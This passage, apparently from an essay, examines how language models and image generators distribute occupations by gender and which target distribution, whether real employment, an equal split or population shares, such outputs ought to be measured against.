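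- The balanced model shows women and men equally, or closer to equally. Users might rate the results lower at first, but long exposure could weaken the stereotypes behind those ratings.

To test whether pictures affect beliefs, Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later they showed the same people altered search results and asked again. They estimated from a regression that replacing an all-male set of pictures with an all-female one would raise people's answers by about 7 percentage points. They measured this small effect immediately after a single viewing, so it may not last.

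Munson and his colleagues took no side on which model a search engine should use. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO? Google image results can shift gender biases* (2015), he accepted that designers might reach different conclusions but wanted them to choose consciously.

The three models describe the gender split within a job, but the balanced model also has a consequence for the jobs given to each gender. By Bayes' rule,

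P(job | woman) = P(woman | job) × P(job) ÷ P(woman)

If women make up half of every job, they also make up half of everyone. P(woman | job) and P(woman) are then equal and cancel in Bayes' rule, so P(job | woman) equals P(job). The same holds for men, so both sexes have the same job distribution.

### Reflecting inequality or correcting it

Kirk and colleagues were certain that language models shouldn't exaggerate occupational segregation, but they were less sure whether models should reflect existing inequality or correct for it.

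The main objection to matching real employment is that it "can naturalize inequities", as Van der Linden and colleagues warn. They treat employment data as a description, not an ideal. Real job shares result from education, working hours, preferences and discrimination, and employment figures don't separate these causes. Kirk and colleagues cite research finding that industries dominated by women pay less than male-dominated industries that require similar skills. Someone who reads a thousand generated profiles sees the clustering without any of its causes, so it can look natural.

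Shrestha and Srinivasan argue that models whose outputs depart from reality are likely to produce misleading information. Correcting for bias can also hide the problem it is meant to address. Gemini's software developers are mostly female, and a reader who took this as accurate would conclude that the industry had no shortage of women. Van der Linden and colleagues give a starker example from Google's image generator, which showed people of colour as Nazi soldiers.

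I find the reply convincing when people use the outputs as evidence, and the objection stronger when the outputs might influence what people aspire to. But GPT-2's 41% is hard to defend on either view, because as a general picture of women's work it is narrower than reality, so it neither reflects the inequality nor corrects it.

### The same 41% in three uses

Suppose a model gives women jobs in GPT-2's proportions, so that 14% of them are waitresses.

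A research team uses the model to simulate 1,000 working women in the United States and asks them about a change to tipping rules. The sample contains 140 waitresses, but a representative sample would contain about 16. If 80% of waitresses and 30% of other women oppose the change, the simulation will show 37% opposition when the true figure is 31%, so the concentration is clearly a fault here. The team could reduce the error by counting each waitress as about a ninth of a response, but weighting cannot add jobs that the model never produced.

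Concentrated roles can affect a simulation's results as well as its job totals. In the simulated chatrooms that Bian and colleagues studied, participants' remarks were more alike when a model had invented the roles than when people had written the roles. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from census data and had a model add details such as occupation. They found that adding more of these details could make the simulation results more biased.

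Asking the model to match real statistics may not help much. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, found that models matched neither real nor uniform distributions, and that changing the prompt generally failed to improve the match. It is safer to take the jobs from official data and specify them one at a time. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) describes 310 agents built this way, with occupations matched to the 2021 census of England and Wales. But matching one attribute doesn't fix the others. The study let GPT-4 choose the agents' gender, and it wrote 200 male biographies and only 102 female ones.

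A novelist asks the same model for one female character and gets a waitress. The 41% top-5 share does no harm here, because the novelist isn't estimating anything and can ask for another character. Real employment would also be an odd target for fiction, since a story set in a diner needs a waitress. The share matters more if a publisher uses the model for 500 children's stories, because about 70 of them would have a waitress as the heroine. Even then, the publisher should care more about the range of jobs the female characters have, and how it compares with the male characters' jobs, than about lowering the top-5 share to 17%.

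Finally, a woman might ask a model for career advice. If she has trained as a nurse, a short list of nursing jobs may be what she needs, so high concentration could be harmless. It would be a fault if the model gave a man with the same training and preferences a different list. Matching real employment would be the wrong goal, because it would steer women towards teaching and men towards truck driving. Spreading the suggestions evenly across occupations would also be wrong, because it would ignore the person's training.

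Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested this kind of equal treatment in advice on negotiating a job offer. In their larger study, they sent 80,000 queries to four models, changing only the candidate's name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salary targets for men, with gaps from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The models also gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher priority for men, although the prompts included no information about the candidates' families.

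The average salary gap in that study was $5,820. In the employment data that van der Linden and colleagues used, the median gap between men's and women's earnings was $7,592, though for a different set of occupations. For people with identical qualifications, equal treatment is a better standard than matching reality, and the advice clearly fails it. The advice might look acceptable or even progressive if compared only with real earnings, because its gap is smaller. Born and colleagues didn't test whether the advice changed what anyone went on to earn.

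### Why one answer can't match a distribution

Researchers need repeated outputs to compare a model's job choices with real employment, because a single answer always has a top-1 share of 100%. About 4% of working women in the United States are registered nurses, for example, but one output can't show how often the model makes a woman a nurse. "Nurse" and "cashier" are both reasonable as single answers. A single answer can still be bad for other reasons, such as being insulting or contradicting the prompt.

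Making each answer more likely to be correct can make the overall distribution less realistic. If a model has to guess the job of a randomly chosen working woman, its best strategy is to say "registered nurse" every time, which is correct about 4% of the time. If it instead drew jobs in proportion to women's real employment, it would be correct with probability Σpᵢ², the Herfindahl index of that employment. This can't exceed the top-1 share, so the model would be right less often, but only this method would produce a realistic population. Van der Linden and colleagues call the first pattern modal and the second distributional.

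### A procedure for justifying the target

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) address which target a model's outputs should match. They asked six models to create a US chief executive 30 times each, and 77% to 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split would be 50.0%. The outputs can't show which of these three figures is the right standard.

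Zheng and colleagues argue that an evaluator has to make and defend four decisions before using any distribution as a target:

1. What are the outputs for, and what counts as one output?
2. Whose representation matters, and why?
3. How much weight does each of those people get?
4. Which data and categories turn the answer into numbers?

One view is that ordinary characters in a named country should reflect that country's residents, with each resident counted equally. The target is then the same for every role, so if 49.8% of residents are women, 49.8% of chief executives and 49.8% of nurses should be women. People who hold this view reject workforce shares as the default because those shares result from unequal access to jobs, but accept them for a declared purpose such as simulating a workforce.

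They applied this to race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, using prompts that required the models to state these attributes. They scored the distance from the target on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The six models' average scores ranged from 0.508 to 0.606. When the target was an even split between categories, the averages ranged from 0.462 to 0.558, and only the bottom two models swapped places in the ranking. The choice of target mattered much more for individual combinations of country, role and attribute, whose scores moved by about 0.3 on average, some up and some down. The finding that these models miss the target is therefore fairly robust, but the result for one role in one country may depend on which target is used.

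The second step is the weakest. A prompt for "a CEO in the United States" names both a job and a country, but Zheng and colleagues use only the country to decide whose representation matters. They acknowledge that others may reject this premise, and that distance from their target doesn't show unfairness without further assumptions.

Their argument is also harder to apply when the prompt fixes the group and leaves the job open. If every working woman in the United States counts equally, 4% of the generated women should be registered nurses, so the target is real employment. That conflicts with their target for prompts that fix the job, which is that women make up 49.8% of every occupation. Women and men would then have the same job distribution, which they don't have in the real workforce.

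Zheng and colleagues could avoid the conflict by rejecting employment shares here too, since the same unequal access to jobs produced them. But they would then need another rule for how common each job should be, and their paper doesn't provide one. Their four questions are still worth answering before anyone calls GPT-2's 41% too high, but no one can use their target to decide whether it is.
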